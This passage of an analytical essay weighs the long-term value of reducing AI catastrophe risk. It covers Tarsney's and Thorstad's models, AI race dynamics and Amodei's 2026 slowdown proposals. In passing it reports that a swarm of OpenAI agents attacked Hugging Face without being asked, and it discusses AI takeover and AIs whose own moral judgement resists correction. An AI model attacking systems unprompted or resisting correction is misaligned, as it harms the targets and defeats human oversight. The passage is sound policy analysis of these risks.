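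He also wants developers to give AI a good moral character, so that it can challenge a user who asks for help with something harmful or short-sighted. This could improve people's decisions if they stay in control, and the AI's behaviour if they don't. But it might conflict with other safety aims, because an AI that acts on its own moral judgement may be harder to correct when that judgement is wrong.

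Bostrom's ranking is too strong if it means that only survival counts. But there is still an unusually good case for prioritizing the prevention of an AI takeover, because control by either humans or AI could last as long as there are stars to use.

### Whether our influence fades too quickly

Tarsney also tests whether anyone can do enough for the distant future to outweigh the good they could do now. He imagines a donor with $1 million. Donating it to public health in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or provide roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. If the donor spent it on reducing existential risk instead, humanity might become slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years.

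He models the value of the second choice as:

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, vₑ is the yearly value of life on Earth, vₛ is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of settled stars t years after the first thousand. Settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, so n(t) grows roughly with the cube of time. The final term is the chance that the donor's influence has lasted until then. That influence ends if a later catastrophe destroys the civilisation the donor helped to save, or once another civilisation would have replaced it had it died out. These events happen at a rate of r per year.

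For p, Tarsney supposes that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. The $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that each star supports 300 million people. The results below count the public health programme as 1:

| Yearly rate r | Value if humanity settles other stars | Value if humanity stays on Earth |
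|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Reducing existential risk is the better choice if r, the rate at which value fades, is below about 0.000135 a year with space settlement, or about 0.000000012 without it. Small changes in r matter so much because value that grows with the cube of time and fades at rate r adds up to a total proportional to 1/r⁴. Making r ten times smaller can make the total ten thousand times larger. If r is one in 100,000 a year, nearly all the value arrives within the first one or two million years, so the donor has little reason to think about billions of years.

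Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that uncertainty about it favours the long-term choice. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle other stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or less. The donation to reduce existential risk is still worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programme. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that stars will power vast numbers of simulated minds raises the ratio to more than 150 billion.

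This last result depends on a future with a one-in-a-trillion probability. The chance that the donor's $1 million brings that future about is roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Tarsney says expected value favours the donation, but admits that relying on such chances may be fanatical. There is no agreed rule for when a probability is small enough to ignore.

The worry is much weaker for large decisions about AI. If a government could reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, p would be 0.01. In Tarsney's model, the benefit would then be about 60 billion years of healthy life, even if humanity never left Earth and r stayed at one in a thousand. Individual donors may also have better odds than his deliberately cautious estimate suggests. He mentions Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. At that rate, $1 million would save an expected 800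 of the eight billion people now alive, more than twice as many as the public health programme would save.

### Whether continuing danger makes survival worth less

Many people who want to reduce existential risk also believe it is high. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this belief weakens their case. Surviving one danger does much less for the distant future if another is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards.

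Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in every century and every century is equally valuable. A civilisation that survives this century can expect five centuries in total, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of getting them by 20 percentage points, so it is worth 0.2 × 5, or one century. If the risk were 1 per cent in every century, a civilisation that survived this one could expect 100 centuries, but removing this century's risk would raise the chance of getting them by only 1 percentage point, so it would still be worth one century.

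The best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon become very low. If risk were 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards, removing this century's risk would be worth about 200 centuries. If risk stayed at 20 per cent per century for five centuries before falling, removing it in the first century alone would be worth about 80 centuries.

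Thorstad thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak. Tarsney also sees reasons for doubt. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but might do little to protect them from AI or engineered plagues. People a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry us now, and later technology may create others.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that he gives too little weight to uncertainty. It quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. It also notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the usual estimate of extinction risk, 0.1 per cent a year, may be at least ten times too high. If the true constant rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 per cent, humanity can expect about 5,500 more years, compared with 1,000 if it is 0.1 per cent.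 A small chance of a much safer future could raise the expected number of years far more.

AI may be an exception to the pattern of one danger after another. If most of its risk comes from the transition to superintelligence, humanity has to survive that transition only once, and a trustworthy superintelligence could then help prevent other disasters. But if each generation of AI brings a new risk, Thorstad's objection applies fully.

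Even then, the objection doesn't defeat the case for a short delay. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the trade-off rule still justifies waiting about 12 years for one more percentage point of safety. Thorstad's argument is much stronger against the claim that AI safety is astronomically more valuable than every other cause.

### Whether to race so that a better actor wins

Some people want to build AI quickly because they fear who would control it if others built it first. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. If the winner of this race could claim other star systems and keep control of them, its values might shape nearly everything that followed.

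Racing helps only if it changes who wins and the winners would use their power differently. Let c be the increase in the better actor's chance of control and u the difference in value between the two actors' futures. Racing raises the risk of catastrophe from x to y. If a catastrophe is worth nothing and W is the average value of the future when racing avoids one, the net gain is:

(1 − x) × c × u − (y − x) × W

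Suppose the better actor's future is worth 1 and its rival's 0.7. Racing raises the better actor's chance of control from 50 to 70 per cent, but also raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 15 per cent. The gain from better control is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. W is 0.91, so the loss from added risk is 0.05 × 0.91 = 0.0455. Racing is slightly better, but it would be worse if it added more than 5.9 percentage points of risk. That limit changes a great deal with the inputs:

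| Value of the rival's future | Added risk worth accepting for 5 points more control | For 20 points more control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.7 | 1.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 0 | 8.2 points | 25.7 points |

Someone who thinks an authoritarian future would be worthless can therefore justify a dangerous race. But even if the better side won, the future might not be much better. MacAskill warns that a democracy that gained overwhelming power could become autocratic once its government no longer needed people's labour. Securing a better future would require limiting the winner's power as well as winning the race.

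The table also assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains any control, but the risk still rises. An agreement to slow down together would lower the risk without changing who was ahead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of catastrophe may not be enough to stop an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In an AI race, everyone suffers if the leader loses control of its AI, including those who waited. If a country's rival will launch its AI anyway and at the same risk, a catastrophe would do the same damage whether the country races or waits, so only the prize for winning affects its decision.

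That conclusion assumes that the rival will launch no matter what the other side does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. Their choice depends on the size of the leader's advantage, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control of AI and uncertainty about the technology. As The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains, some combinations of these factors lead both states to pause and others lead both to race. Both may also prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower tries to catch up.

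In this model, a bigger prize leaves less room for agreement. A politician who believes the winner will own the galaxies has more reason to race than one who expects only a stronger economy. Credible promises to share the resources of space would help with safety as well as fairness, because they would make losing the race less frightening.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, for two reasons (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thinks a more capable swarm with similarly bad aims could cause catastrophic damage.

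He argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but researchers can learn far more from present models.

Suppose two extra years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, raising the chance of success by about 5 per cent in relative terms. The delay would put only four in ten billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year would add up to 0.2 per cent. About 1.5 per cent of people now alive would die during the wait. Each of these losses is smaller than the gain, so the delay would be worthwhile even if only people now alive count.

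If two years of work cut the risk only from 10 to 9.9 per cent, the gain would be about 0.1 per cent, less than the loss from the background risk. Amodei's case therefore depends on how much safety research can achieve in that time, which he judges rather than measures.

His plan has three steps. Each leading AI company would let independent evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek wider agreements, including with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version.

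These measures would buy much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume developers keep applying the rule as AI advances. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. The promise may still be useful practice, as Lifland says, but it can't provide the time Amodei asked for.

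Amodei rejects a complete pause because he thinks that it is infeasible, that AI has great benefits, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

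The concern about China is a serious objection to a long slowdown by one side. It is a much weaker objection to a delay shorter than the leader's advantage, because the leader should lose little control, and it doesn't apply to a slowdown that both sides follow.

Verification is a harder problem. The New Indian Express notes that the nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a more powerful AI may also look from outside like one answering users' questions. Evaluators could check American companies from the inside, but China would also have to admit inspectors or let others track its computing power.

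Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed eager to slow down in September. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. MacAskill suggests they might reconsider because leaders who already hold power have a lot to lose from an economy that doubles every six months. Each country would also probably discover quickly if the other broke an agreement, so they could cooperate one step at a time. But he worries that AI could advance so fast near the end that a country would be tempted to cheat and overtake its rival before anyone noticed.
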